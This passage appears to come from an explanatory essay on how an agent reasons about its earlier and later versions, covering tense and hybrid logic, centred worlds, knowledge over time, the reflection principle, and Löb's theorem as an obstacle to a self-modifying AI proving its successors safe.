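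A0 could store a list of the things it cannot do instead of storing the time, just as a person might write down what they want to learn and tick the items off later. With X for a set of tasks, the thought is ∃X(∀x(Xx ↔ ¬C(x)) ∧ F∀x(Xx → C(x))). The list works as long as the range of tasks stays fixed. If the second ∀x covers only tasks that still exist at the later time, it skips any task that has disappeared, and the formula can be true even though the agent never learned that task. Kocurek also objects that the method does not help with comparisons.

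### More capable than I am

"My successor will be more capable than I am" compares levels of capability at two times. A one-place predicate Cap(x), "x is capable", cannot express this comparison. Suppose the agent takes a test scored from 0 to 100 and counts as capable if it scores at least 80. If A0 scores 60 and A1, the last version, scores 70, the comparison is true but F Cap(a) is false. If A0 scores 90 and A1 scores 85, F Cap(a) is true but the comparison is false.

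A two-place predicate More(x, y), "x is more capable than y", also fails under F. F More(a, a) means that at some later time the agent will be more capable than it is at that same time, which is impossible. Kamp's N does not help, because N More(a, a) compares the agent now with itself now. Kocurek begins with the same puzzle about possible worlds, "I could have been taller than I actually am", and reports a proof that standard first-order modal logic cannot express this sentence, even with an operator for "actually".

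A solution that works is to store the present degree and compare it later. Let Deg(x, d) mean that x has degree of capability d:

∃d(Deg(a, d) ∧ F∃e(Deg(a, e) ∧ d < e))

At time 0, Deg(a, d) fixes d at 60. F then moves the evaluation to time 1, where Deg(a, e) fixes e at 70. The variable d still stands for 60 because its quantifier lies outside F. Since 60 < 70, the formula is true. If the scores were 90 and 85, it would be false.

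In the many-agent model, the second half becomes F∃y∃e(Succ(a, y) ∧ Deg(y, e) ∧ d < e), which requires only that *some* successor surpass the agent. After copying, B1 may surpass the agent while C1 does not, so an agent that may copy itself has to decide whether "my successor" means at least one successor or all of them.

Kocurek thinks that the method of degrees works but is a roundabout way of stating a relation between individuals in different worlds. It also assumes that there are such things as degrees of happiness or difficulty, which some philosophers would rather not assume. This assumption is not much of a problem for a program that takes a test at each step. Kocurek also objects that relations between versions need not be comparisons, as in "I will cherish the person I once was", and this objection is harder to avoid. In the review example, A1 may resent the version that accepted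 the invitation, but it does not follow that A1 has more or less of anything than A0.

Kocurek's solution is to let predicates apply to individuals *as they are* at a given world or time. Let aₛ stand for the agent as it is at the time stored in s. Then the two sentences have the same form:

- ↓s.F More(a, aₛ): the agent will be more capable than it is now.
- ↓s.F Resents(a, aₛ): the agent will resent itself as it is now.

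More(a, aₛ) is true at time 1 if and only if the pair (a, 1) stands in the More relation to the pair (a, 0). Each pair consists of an agent and a time, so it is effectively a version of the agent. The one-agent model can therefore represent versions as separate things, as long as its predicates can relate such pairs.

### Capable by whose standard?

The formulas do not define "more capable", and that relation may itself vary with time. Kocurek illustrates this with recordings of the soprano Maria Callas. By the standards of 1980, the Callas of 1951 may sound better than the Callas of 1954. By the standards of 2014, the reverse may be true of the same performances because tastes have changed.

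In ↓s.F More(a, aₛ), the predicate More lies under F, so the later version's standards decide the comparison. If A0 wants to compare by its own standards, it has to store the later time, return to the present, and only then make the comparison:

↓s.F↓t.@ₛMore(aₜ, aₛ)

The two formulas can differ in truth value. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes a case where this matters. Cheragh has been planning a novel for five years. If she writes it, she will acquire higher literary standards, and the novel will meet her present standards but not the new ones. She would then wish she had not written it. If she does not write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the novel would have met them, and wish she had written it.

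Suppose Cheragh asks whether she would be a more accomplished novelist after writing the book. She would be by her present standards, since the novel would be good by those standards, but she might not be by her later standards if the novel would be poor by them and writing a poor novel is no more of an accomplishment than writing none. Hybrid logic can distinguish these two readings of her question, but it does not determine which one she should act on.

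Using numbers does not remove the problem, because a test score depends on the standard built into the test. A version that has become better at proofs and worse at languages has no single degree of capability until someone decides how much each skill counts. Utilities are even harder to compare. A0's values of 10, 5 and 0 for the review could be 100, 50 and 0 without changing any of its choices, so we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether A0 cares more about the review than A1 cares about avoiding the work. Pettigrew treats comparing the utilities of different selves as a separate problem.

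### Knowing everything except which version one is

An agent can know how all its versions compare and still not know which of them it is. The philosopher John Perry introduced cases that show why this matters for action. In one, Jane knows that a committee meeting starts at noon. She sees on her watch that it is almost noon and dashes off, explaining that the meeting starts *now*. Although "noon" and "now" refer to the same time, only "The meeting starts now" explains why she left at that moment. Perry calls a word like "now" an *essential indexical*.

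John Perry's best-known case about persons involves Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the library at Stanford. Lingens finds a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. However much he reads, he still does not know that *he* is Lingens or that *this* is the aisle the book describes. In 1979 David Lewis gave an extreme version of the case, in which two gods know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is.

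If beliefs only ruled out possible worlds, the gods would have nothing left to learn. Lewis concluded that believing something is ascribing a property to oneself. An equivalent approach uses *centred worlds*, each a possible world together with an individual and a time within it. "I am on the tallest mountain" is true at one god's centre and false at the other's, although the world is the same.

Prior had already applied the methods of tense logic to persons in "Egocentric Logic" (1968). In that logic, "standing" is true at some persons and false at others, just as "it is raining" is true at some times and false at others. A sentence that is true at only one person can serve as that person's name. Prior regarded tense logic as fundamental, but he found it hard to believe that persons were merely propositions of a special kind. One can use the formal method without accepting that claim.

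Centred worlds give an exact description of the program that copied itself. Suppose B1 counts as the original because it stayed on the old machine, while C1 is the new copy. Both wake with A0's memories and cannot yet tell which machine they are running on. They know every impersonal fact about their world w, including that B1 is the original. Let o mean "I am the original". From either centre, both centres are accessible:

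| | At B1's centre | At C1's centre |
|---|---|---|
| o | true | false |
| □o, "I know that I am the original" | false | false |
| □¬o, "I know that I am not the original" | false | false |
| □A, for any impersonal truth A | true | true |

If a screen on machine 2 then displays "copy", C1 can rule out B1's centre and learn that it is the copy, without learning anything new about w.

Adele Lopez proposes a related distinction for robots in *0th person and 1st person logic*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In her example, three robots have sensors for red light. A robot may know exactly which world it is in and still be unable to tell whether "my sensor sees red" is true, because it does not know which robot it is. Lopez therefore gives the robot two logics. In 0th-person logic, the meaning of a sentence is a set of worlds, and the robot judges the sentence True or False. In 1st-person logic,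 the meaning is a set of *experiences*, which are combinations of sensor values, and the robot judges the sentence Here or Absent. Judgements of Here or Absent hold only for the robot making them at that time, so Lopez recommends 0th-person sentences for messages to other agents and to one's own future self. For example, A0 should leave its successors the note "A0 ran on machine 1 on Monday" rather than "I am running on machine 1", which would mislead C1.

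One commenter asks why the robot needs a second logic when it could use a variable X for "the agent I am". Lopez replies that "X sees red" has no truth value until something fixes X, and that if a quantifier does so, all the robots will agree on the answer. This is right about ordinary sentences, but a centred world fixes X without a quantifier, by supplying the individual at which to evaluate the sentence. Centred worlds also make finer distinctions than experiences do. Before the screen lights up, B1 and C1 have the same sensor values and memories, and therefore the same experience, so "I am the original" corresponds to one of the two centres but to no set of experiences.

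Predictions about one's own future are harder. In the comments, Lopez suggests that a robot could recognise its later versions by their memory of its present experience. This amounts to a definition of Succ that excludes any version that has lost its memory. Another commenter tests the idea with repeated copying. At time 1, the original sees "O" and its copy sees "C". At time 2, the copy is itself copied, and the three robots see "OO", "CO" and "CC". Lopez tentatively gives equal weight to all the robots that remember the previous moment. Before the copying, the probability of "I will see O" is then 1/2, and the probabilities for time 2 are 1/2 for "OO" and 1/4 each for "CO" and "CC".

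If the original made both copies at once, the same rule would give each of the three robots 1/3. An agent that dreads what the original will see would therefore pay to make the copies that way, even though the same three robots would result either way. The commenter objects that the rule makes it worth paying for pointless changes like this, and even for making extra copies and then deleting them. The objection seems strong, but the commenter concedes that every other approach they know of also has problems, and Lopez notes that her framework does not require equal weights.

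A0 can make some of this uncertainty irrelevant by choosing its instructions carefully. Suppose it wants the original to stop and the copy to continue. Neither B1 nor C1 can follow the instruction "stop if you are the original" until it knows which one it is. But if both can send commands to machine 1, either can follow the instruction "shut down the program on machine 1" without knowing whether it will be shutting itself down.

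## What one version knows and believes about another

The two copies in the last example had the same memories and lacked only the knowledge of which was which. An earlier and a later version usually differ more. A1 may have forgotten things A0 knew, or learned things A0 did not know. Logicians describe these changes by combining a knowledge operator with the tense operator X.

### Forgetting and learning

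Let K now stand for "the agent knows that". Evaluated today, KXp means that A0 knows that p will be true tomorrow, and XKp means that tomorrow A1 will know that p is true. Two formulas connect them:

- *Perfect recall*, KXp → XKp: whatever A0 knows will be true tomorrow, A1 will know tomorrow.
- *No learning*, XKp → KXp: whatever A1 will know tomorrow, A0 already knows will be true then.

*Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* (Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, 2018) gives an agent a *local state* at each moment, containing all its information. The agent cannot distinguish two moments, on the same history or on different ones, if its local state is the same at both. It knows whatever is true at every moment it cannot distinguish from the present one. An agent has perfect recall if, whenever it cannot distinguish two moments, it went through the same sequence of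 local states before each. An agent does not learn if, whenever it cannot distinguish two moments, it will go through the same sequence of local states after each.

A coin under a cup gives a counterexample to each formula. The coin lies heads up on history H and tails up on history T, and nobody touches it. Let p mean "the coin lies heads up", and let H0 and H1 be today and tomorrow on H.

In the first model, A0 has seen the coin but erases the memory overnight. At H0, A0 can rule out T, so KXp is true. At H1, A1 can no longer distinguish H from T, so Kp is false at H1 and XKp is false at H0. In the second model, A0 has not looked, and A1 lifts the cup. At H0, A0 cannot rule out T, so KXp is false. But A1 will see heads, so XKp is true at H0.

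| | KXp at H0 | XKp at H0 | Formula that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 has erased the memory | true | false | perfect recall |
| A1 has looked under the cup | false | true | no learning |

The other formula holds in each model. A version that looks under one cup and forgets what was under another breaks both.

An agent with perfect recall can still lose some knowledge, so A1 may not know everything A0 knew. Witzel (2018), in *Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators in S5 and sub-S5*, points out that an agent that learns p can no longer know that it does not know p. The formula allows this because it covers only what A0 knows about *tomorrow*. Before lifting the cup, A0 knows that it does not know p, but it does not know that A1 will not know p.

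The formula also assumes that the agent always knows what time it is. Suppose A0 knows today that the review is due tomorrow, but from tomorrow on it has no calendar and every day looks the same. On the due date, it cannot tell whether the date has already passed. Today, then, KXp is true and XKp is false, although the agent forgets nothing. Even without a clock, perfect recall guarantees that if A0 knows that something is true now and always will be, every later version will know it too.

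Halpern and colleagues show that perfect recall generally requires an unbounded number of local states, because the agent may have to distinguish infinitely many pasts. A program with fixed memory can therefore have perfect recall only if its possible pasts are sufficiently limited. The absent-minded driver, a puzzle in decision theory, is about an agent that lacks perfect recall.

Recall is less attractive when K stands for belief. Suppose A0 is certain that the coin lies tails up, but it lies heads up. With perfect recall and a clock, A1 considers a history possible only if it continues one that A0 considered possible. A0 has ruled out H, so A1 cannot consider H possible. If A1 lifts the cup and sees heads, no history remains possible for it, so it believes every sentence, like the agent at world v in the two-world model. In Witzel's framework, later versions cannot recover from this. An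 agent that may be wrong needs a way to revise its beliefs, and degrees of belief make that easier to describe.

### Tomorrow's probability as a guide for today

A0 can accept anything that it knows A1 will know, but it needs some other reason to adopt an opinion that A1 will merely hold. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for this, the *reflection principle*. Let P0(A) and P1(A) be the probabilities that A0 and A1 give to a claim A. Then:

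P0(A | P1(A) = x) = x

The left side is the *conditional probability* that A0 gives to A, supposing that A1's probability for A will be x. A0 thus treats A1 as an expert.

Suppose A is the claim that the friend's book is good, and A0 will read the first chapter tonight. It thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the chapter will be lively, in which case A1 will give A a probability of 0.9. Otherwise the chapter will be dull, and A1 will give A a probability of 0.3. By the reflection principle, A0's conditional probabilities for A are also 0.9 and 0.3. Its probability today must then be:

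P0(A) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54

The same calculation works for any number of possible values. By the rules of probability, P0(A) is the sum over all x of P0(P1(A) = x) × P0(A | P1(A) = x). Reflection lets us replace the second factor with x, so the sum becomes the expected value of P1(A). A0 may be sure that it will change its mind, but it cannot expect to change it in a particular direction on average. If its probability today were 0.7 and it expected P1(A) to be lower on average, it should already have lowered its own probability to match.

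Matching the average of A1's possible probabilities is a weaker requirement than treating A1 as an expert. Suppose A0 gives A a probability of 0.5 and knows that A1 will toss a coin and adopt 0.9 or 0.1 depending on the result. The expected value is 0.5, which matches A0's probability, but A0 has no reason to give A a probability of 0.9 if it supposes that A1 will adopt 0.9.

Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a more general principle that also applies to vague opinions. It requires only that today's opinion lie within the range of opinions one may later hold. In his example, a weather forecaster announces one evening that the chance of rain is 50%, although in every scenario his own procedures will lead him to announce less than 20% the next morning. He can therefore know in the evening that his forecast is a poor estimate of the morning one.

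### Later versions that are not experts

Critics of the reflection principle describe agents that foresee a change in their opinions and have good reason to ignore it. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, collects the standard cases:

- *The drug.* In an example by David Christensen, A0 is certain that it will take a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms.
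- *The forgotten dinner.* In an example by William Talbott, A0 is eating spaghetti. A1 will have forgotten this and will remember only that it has spaghetti at one dinner in ten.
- *The road to Shangri-La.* In an example by Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a coin to decide whether to take A0 there by the mountains or by the sea. If they go by sea, they will replace its memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. A0 is now in the mountains.
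- *The magician.* In an example by Patrick Maher, A0 is 90% sure that its friend Persi knows how a fair coin landed. Persi is so eloquent that A1 will be certain of whatever he reports.

| Claim | A1's probability | A0's reasonable probability, given A1's |
|---|---|---|
| I can fly | 0.99 | close to 0 |
| I had spaghetti | 0.10 | close to 1 |
| I came by the mountains | 0.50 | 1 |
| The coin landed heads (if Persi reports heads) | 1 | 0.95 |

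If Reflection held, the last two columns would be equal. In the magician's case, 0.95 is the 0.90 chance that Persi knows the result plus the 0.05 chance that he guesses it correctly.

A traveller who reaches Shangri-La by the mountains loses no memories, because the monks replace memories only on the sea route. Perfect recall still fails, because A0 can tell the two routes apart while in the mountains, but A1 would have the same memories on arrival either way. So whether an agent has perfect recall depends on what would have happened in other histories as well as on what happens in this one.

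Copying raises a different problem because there may be no single "tomorrow's probability". The forum post *Person moments make sense of anthropics* lists five cases from Arntzenius that appear to violate Reflection, including *Duplication*. If B1 gives A a probability of 0.9 and C1 gives it 0.3, Reflection does not specify which of them A0 should follow.

Defenders of Reflection appeal to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent finds individually acceptable but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the agent can fly. A0 will sell the ticket for 1 cent before taking the drug, and A1 will buy it back for 99 cents afterward. The agent has then lost 98 cents, whether or not it can fly.

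Christensen replies that beliefs held at different times need not be consistent with one another, just as two people's beliefs need not be. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because an agent that draws inferences and makes plans needs its earlier and later selves to fit together better than two strangers do. Briggs adds that a Dutch book can also reveal *self-doubt*, which is different from incoherence. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, but someone who only believes that they hold both beliefs may be right, and so is coherent. In the same way, A0 is right to expect that the drug will mislead A1. If A0 became more confident that it can fly, that would protect it from the bets but give it a worse opinion. This answer seems right. Van Fraassen himself no longer relied on Dutch books in 1995.

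### Which later versions to trust

The usual repair is to defer to A1 only if one expects it to have learned by reliable means and lost nothing. Briggs makes this exact in a principle called Qualified Reflection. Suppose that exactly one of several pieces of evidence, B1 to Bn, will represent everything A1 has learned (here the letter B stands for evidence, not for a copied program). A0 should obey Reflection if it is certain of two things:

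- After learning any of these, A1's probability for A will be the one that A0 now gives to A on the supposition that this evidence is true. This way of updating is called *conditionalization*.
- Whatever A1 takes as its evidence will be true.

The book example shows why these conditions are enough. If A1 conditionalizes, its probability after reading a lively chapter is 0.9 because P0(A | lively) was 0.9. Since A1 will not mistake a dull chapter for a lively one, A0 can infer from P1(A) = 0.9 that the chapter is lively. Several pieces of evidence might lead A1 to the same probability x, but A0's conditional probability for A is x given each of them, so it is also x given that one of them is true.

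The drug violates the first condition if it makes A1 overconfident, and the second if it makes A1 believe in evidence that does not exist. The forgotten dinner, the road to Shangri-La and the magician all violate the first. Qualified Reflection can still require A0 to change an opinion that it would like to keep. In a case by Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small university has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis but knows that such scientists usually come to doubt their discoveries within months, and with good reason. Briggs concludes that the scientist should lower their confidence now if they expect to receive true evidence and respond to it soundly.

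Hardly any agent is *certain* that it will always update correctly. For the others, Briggs subtracts a correction:

P0(A | P1(A) = x) = x − D

D is how much A0 expects x to exceed the probability that A1's true evidence would support, given that A1 ends up at x. In the magician's case, D is 0.05. If Persi speaks faster when he is guessing, D is still 0.05, because A0 expects A1 to be overconfident by 0.5 in one tenth of the cases where it becomes certain of heads, and by nothing in the rest. The equation follows from the rules of probability alone, but it is useful only if A0 can estimate D from what it knows about A1.

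The repair is circular if a "reliable" version is one whose opinions A0 ought to adopt, since the principle then amounts to "defer to A1 when you should defer to A1". Briggs avoids this by stating both conditions in terms of A0's own probabilities. The drawback is that A1 counts as reliable only if it reasons as A0 would now, with more evidence, which excludes a version that has found better methods of reasoning. Briggs discusses a student who expects to become a theist at a university where all the professors think that people may choose their beliefs. The student can defer to their later self if the university will make them sensitive to new evidence, but not if it will lead them to reject conditionalization for good reasons.

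The account also offers little to an agent that expects A1 to have thought more without gathering more evidence. The probabilities in Briggs's proof obey the ordinary axioms, so A0 is already certain of every logical truth. Weaker forms of self-trust, such as those of logical inductors, are meant for agents without that certainty. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for an agent that wants to prove that all its successor's conclusions are true.

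One could instead define reliability by track record. A version is reliable about a kind of claim if, for example, about 90% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.9 turn out to be true. This definition is not circular, because it does not mention deference, and it can cover a successor with better methods. But A0 still has to judge whether its records are accurate and whether past successes are a guide to a version that does not exist yet. It must rely on its own memory and judgement for that, so it cannot justify all its trust in itself independently. This limit on justification does not make the definition circular, and it applies to trust in other people too.

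### When to follow an earlier version

An agent that has forgotten something should defer to its earlier self. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, adds a backward-looking principle to van Fraassen's forward-looking one and combines them into a "full reflection principle". In its simplest form, the backward-looking principle mirrors Reflection: P1(A | P0(A) = x) = x, so A1 treats A0 as the expert. In the forgotten dinner example, if A1 finds a note in its own handwriting that reads "spaghetti tonight", it should give up its credence of 0.10 and believe the note.

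A general rule that the later version, A1, should defer to the earlier version, A0, would be absurd, because an agent that always followed its earlier opinions could never learn. A1 should defer to A0 if A0 had all the relevant evidence that A1 has, and more, and judged it at least as well. If A1 still has everything that A0 relied on and has learned more since, A0's probability adds nothing unless A1 has reason to think that A0 was better at judging.

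Often each version has evidence that the other lacks. Suppose A0 read the lively chapter, recorded a probability of 0.9 that the book is good, and then forgot the chapter. A1 has since heard that a critic disliked the book, which is three times as likely if the book is not good as if it is. A1 should not simply copy the 0.9. It can use it as a starting point:

- With the record: the odds that the book is good were 9 to 1. The critic's verdict divides them by three, giving 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75.
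- Without the record: A1 starts from 0.54, the probability before anyone read the chapter. Odds of 54 to 46 become 18 to 46, or a probability of about 0.28.

The calculation assumes that, given how good the book is, the chapter and the critic's verdict are independent. If the critic read only that chapter, A1 would be counting some of the evidence twice. If A0 records its reasons as well as its number, A1 can check for overlap.

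Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that, for judging rationality, the relation between two versions of one person is not importantly different from the relation between two people. If so, A1 should treat the note as it would treat testimony from anyone equally well informed. This seems right for the note, since its value depends on what its writer knew, not on who the writer was. But it does not follow that A0 may be as indifferent to A1's opinions as to a stranger's, because, as Briggs's reply to Christensen suggests, A0's plans depend on A1 in a way that they rarely depend on strangers.

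The case for following A0 is strongest when A1's judgement is damaged, but A1 may then be unable to recognise the damage. A note that reads "You have taken LSQ and cannot fly" helps only if A1 still trusts notes more than its own conviction. Van Fraassen takes his paper's title from Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would change what he wanted. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast with a rope, which, unlike a note, worked whether or not he still agreed with his earlier decision.

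A record also helps little when the versions differ in their standards rather than their evidence. If Cheragh noted before writing her novel that it would be good, and she now finds it poor, the note may have been correct by her earlier standards, and it contains nothing she has forgotten.

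## Löb's theorem and trust in a successor's proofs

A successor with a good track record can still be wrong about any particular claim. If A0 wants a guarantee that A1's conclusions are true, it can have both versions accept only what they can prove from axioms A0 already accepts. A0 could then reach the same conclusions itself, given enough time. But a theorem that the logician Martin Hugo Löb proved in the 1950s implies that, unless the axioms are inconsistent, A0 cannot use them to prove that everything A1 proves from them is true.

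### Provability as a box

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms with rules of deduction. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for addition, multiplication and induction on the natural numbers. PA's sentences are about numbers, but one can code every sentence and proof as a number, so T can express "T contains a proof of A" as a statement about numbers. Provability logic abbreviates this statement as □A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, provability in a fixed theory of arithmetic has a unique and unproblematic meaning, unlike necessity and knowledge.

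The notation T ⊢ A means that T proves A. It belongs to our description of T, whereas □A is a sentence in T's own language. Three *derivability conditions* connect the two:

- *Necessitation*: if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. Checking a proof is a finite computation, and T can reproduce any finite computation.
- *Distribution*: T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). A proof of A → B, a proof of A and one further step make a proof of B.
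- *Provable necessitation*: T ⊢ □A → □□A. T can prove the general fact that whatever it proves, it also proves to be provable.

Sevilla Molina points out in *Provability predicate* that these conditions closely match the principles of modal logic. Distribution is axiom K and provable necessitation is axiom 4. The conditions do not include the truth axiom, □A → A. If all its instances hold, whatever T proves is true, and T is *sound*. Nearly all mathematicians believe that PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers, which would make PA sound, but it does not follow that PA can prove every instance of the truth axiom.

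### The proof

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. For any property of sentences that T can express, the *diagonal lemma* guarantees a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to the claim that ψ has that property. ψ refers to itself by describing a recipe for constructing a sentence, and following the recipe produces ψ.

Let A be any sentence, and let the property be "if T proves it, then A". Assume that T ⊢ □A → A for this A.

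| Line | T proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → A) | By the diagonal lemma, ψ amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then A". |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → A)) | Necessitation, applied to the left-to-right half of line 1: T can check its own proof of that half. |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → A) | Distribution: a proof of ψ would give a proof of "if T proves ψ, then A". |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □A) | Distribution again: with a proof that T proves ψ, this would give a proof of A. |
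| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | Provable necessitation: if T proves ψ, it also proves that it does. |
| 6 | □ψ → □A | From lines 4 and 5: if T proves ψ, it proves A. |
| 7 | □ψ → A | From line 6 and the assumption: if T proves ψ, then A is true. |
| 8 | ψ | From line 7 and the right-to-left half of line 1: T has just proved what ψ amounts to. |
| 9 | □ψ | Necessitation, applied to line 8. |
| 10 | A | From lines 7 and 9. |

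So if T proves □A → A, it already proves A. The argument needs this assumption only at line 7. T proves □A → A for each of its theorems A, but these instances are useless because T can prove A without them.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which A is 0 = 1. "If T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T is consistent, so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1. Löb's theorem answered a question from Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. If H is such a sentence, T proves □H → H, so by the theorem T proves H.

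T also proves Löb's theorem about itself, which is written □(□A → A) → □A. The modal logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, adds this formula to K as an axiom.

### What A0 would have to prove

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to programs that modify themselves in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A property *tiles* if an agent that has it does not want its successors to lose it. The property here is acting only on proofs.

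Fallenstein and Soares argue in *Vingean Reflection* that A0 must reason about a more capable A1 in general terms, since an A0 that could predict A1's actions in detail would already be as smart as A1. They doubt that real agents would act entirely on formal proofs, but in 2015 they considered proof the best available model of such abstract reasoning.

The obstacle follows from five premises:

1. *Proof before action.* A0 does something only if T proves that it is safe. Creating A1 is such an act, and it is safe only if everything A1 then does is safe.
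2. *Same theory.* A1 follows the same rule, with the same theory T.
3. *No forecast.* A0 cannot work out which acts A1 will choose, so it has to approve A1 on the basis of A1's rule.
4. *Löb's conditions.* T satisfies the derivability conditions and the diagonal lemma.
5. *Consistency.* T does not prove a contradiction.

To approve A1, A0 needs a proof in T, for each act b that will be open to A1, that if A1 does b, then b is safe. A1's rule is to do b only if □Safe(b), so A0 can prove that if A1 does b, then □Safe(b). To finish the argument, A0 also needs to prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b). By Löb's theorem, a consistent T proves this only for acts that it already proves to be safe. If any other act will be open to A1, A0 cannot approve A1.

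Suppose that A1 will control a valve that would flood a cellar if opened, and that T proves ¬Safe(open). Then □Safe(open) → Safe(open) reduces to ¬□Safe(open), which means that T does not prove that opening the valve is safe. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so ¬□Safe(open) implies that T is consistent, which T cannot prove if it is consistent. A0 therefore cannot show, from A1's rule alone, that A1 will leave the valve shut. A0 could write a ban on opening the valve into A1's program, but this would not protect against dangers that A0 has not discovered.

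The forum post *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes a similar failure in a sequence of agents that all use PA. An agent quits, even though its successor would not "explode", because PA cannot rule out that PA is inconsistent. If it were, the successor's first search for a proof would succeed whatever it was looking for.

### Which premise to give up

A0 could avoid needing a forecast by making every decision itself. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine learns □A but not A. To establish A, it has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows the proof will pass. A machine can have the same problem with its own proofs. It may have a short proof that a proof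 of A exists, while the proof of A itself is too long for it to write out.

The machine could relax *proof before action* and accept □A wherever it would accept A. That solves both problems, but Weaver describes two more that remain. One is that the machine may prove "A or □A" without proving either half. The act seems permissible whichever half holds, but the relaxed rule still requires a proof of one of them.

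The other problem concerns general statements. T can prove that for every number n, T proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". If n does not code such a proof, a computation confirms this. If it does, T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could infer "every instance is true" from "T proves each instance", it would prove its own consistency.

Weaver's solution adds to T a predicate *assertible*, which means that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. An axiom allows the step from A to "A is assertible". The logic has neither the reverse axiom nor the law of excluded middle, because adding either would bring the contradictions back. The enlarged theory proves that all its theorems are assertible. Weaver then lets the machine act on "A is assertible" whenever it could act on A. The machine can now infer from "A or □A" that A is assertible, whichever half is true.

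This solution is elegant, but it is safe only if the starting theory is sound, which the machine cannot check. Weaver shows that if the starting theory is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", which is consistent but unsound, the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. It then proves the same of every other sentence, so the new rule would permit any act.

Approving an independent successor is harder still, because A0 must endorse every judgement A1 might make, not just one. Weaver suggests that A1 could be limited to proving theorems, or that a self-modifying machine could be barred from rewriting parts of its code. For successors that do act, he lets all versions share one theory but gives them different standards. A0 must prove that its goal is assertible to degree κ₀, where degree 2 means "it is assertible that the goal is assertible", and so on. A1 needs only degree κ₁, and an axiom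 states that κ₀ = κ₁ + 1. The degree falls by one at every handover, but no axiom gives any degree a value, so the sequence has no fixed end. Ordinary natural numbers cannot decrease forever, so they cannot satisfy all these axioms. Weaver accepts that the construction is nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard solution.

*Proof before action* also faces a more basic objection. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent's memory can become corrupted, so any proof about its environment depends on assumed probabilities that its records are accurate. Such a proof is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noting that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that act on probabilities.

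Giving up *Löb's conditions* means using a weaker arithmetic. Some theories that cannot prove that every two numbers have a product can prove versions of their own consistency. But A0 would have to do without ordinary arithmetic, and it needs soundness, which is stronger than consistency. Giving up *consistency* is pointless, because an inconsistent T proves that every act is safe.

The forum post *escaping the loebian obstacle* proposes that an agent could believe, outside its logic L, that L is sound. It could then accept a proof in L from any source. One reply is that the agent now uses a new system, L′, which includes the soundness of L but not its own. The agent can trust others that use L, but not those that use L′, so the proposal implicitly gives up *same theory*.

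### A weaker theory for each successor

To give up *same theory* openly, start with PA and build stronger theories on top of it:

- R1 is PA plus every sentence of the form "if PA proves A, then A".
- R2 is R1 plus every sentence of the form "if R1 proves A, then A".
- R3 is R2 plus every sentence of the form "if R2 proves A, then A".

A0 uses R3 for its proofs, A1 uses R2, A2 uses R1 and A3 uses PA. A1 will do b only if R2 proves Safe(b). "If R2 proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)" is an axiom of R3, so A0 can prove that whatever A1 does will be safe. A1's acts include creating A2, which A1 must also prove safe first. Löb's theorem does not interfere, because the box in A0's axiom stands for provability in R2, not in R3.

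| Version | Theory | Theories it can prove sound | Its own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | R3 | R2, R1, PA | not provable |
| A1 | R2 | R1, PA | not provable |
| A2 | R1 | PA | not provable |
| A3 | PA | none of the four | not provable |

Each version can trust the next, but the next version can prove less than the one before it. Suppose a pump will flood the cellar if an endless search ever finds a contradiction in R2, so that leaving the pump on is safe if and only if R2 is consistent. A0 can prove that R2 is consistent and leave the pump on, but A1 cannot prove it and has to switch the pump off.

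No choice of theories avoids this loss. Suppose T proves every instance of "if U proves A, then A". If U proves A, the proof can be checked in T, so T proves that U proves A, and therefore proves A. T therefore proves everything that U proves. T also proves that U is consistent, which U itself cannot prove if it is consistent.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* states the result for an agent that proves only that its successor's theory is *consistent*, but the result is false in that form. PA plus "PA is consistent" proves the consistency of PA plus "PA is inconsistent", but the second theory is not weaker, because it proves that PA is inconsistent and the first theory refutes this. The example also shows that A0 should not settle for consistency, because a successor with a consistent theory may still act on false conclusions.

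The difference between consistency and soundness also determines whether the line of successors must end. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, note that logicians can construct endless descending chains of artificial theories ordered by consistency strength. They prove that no such chain exists if the theories are sound and each proves the next one sound. Here "sound" means sound for statements of the form "for every set of numbers, ...", and the theories must extend ACA₀, a basic theory of numbers and sets.

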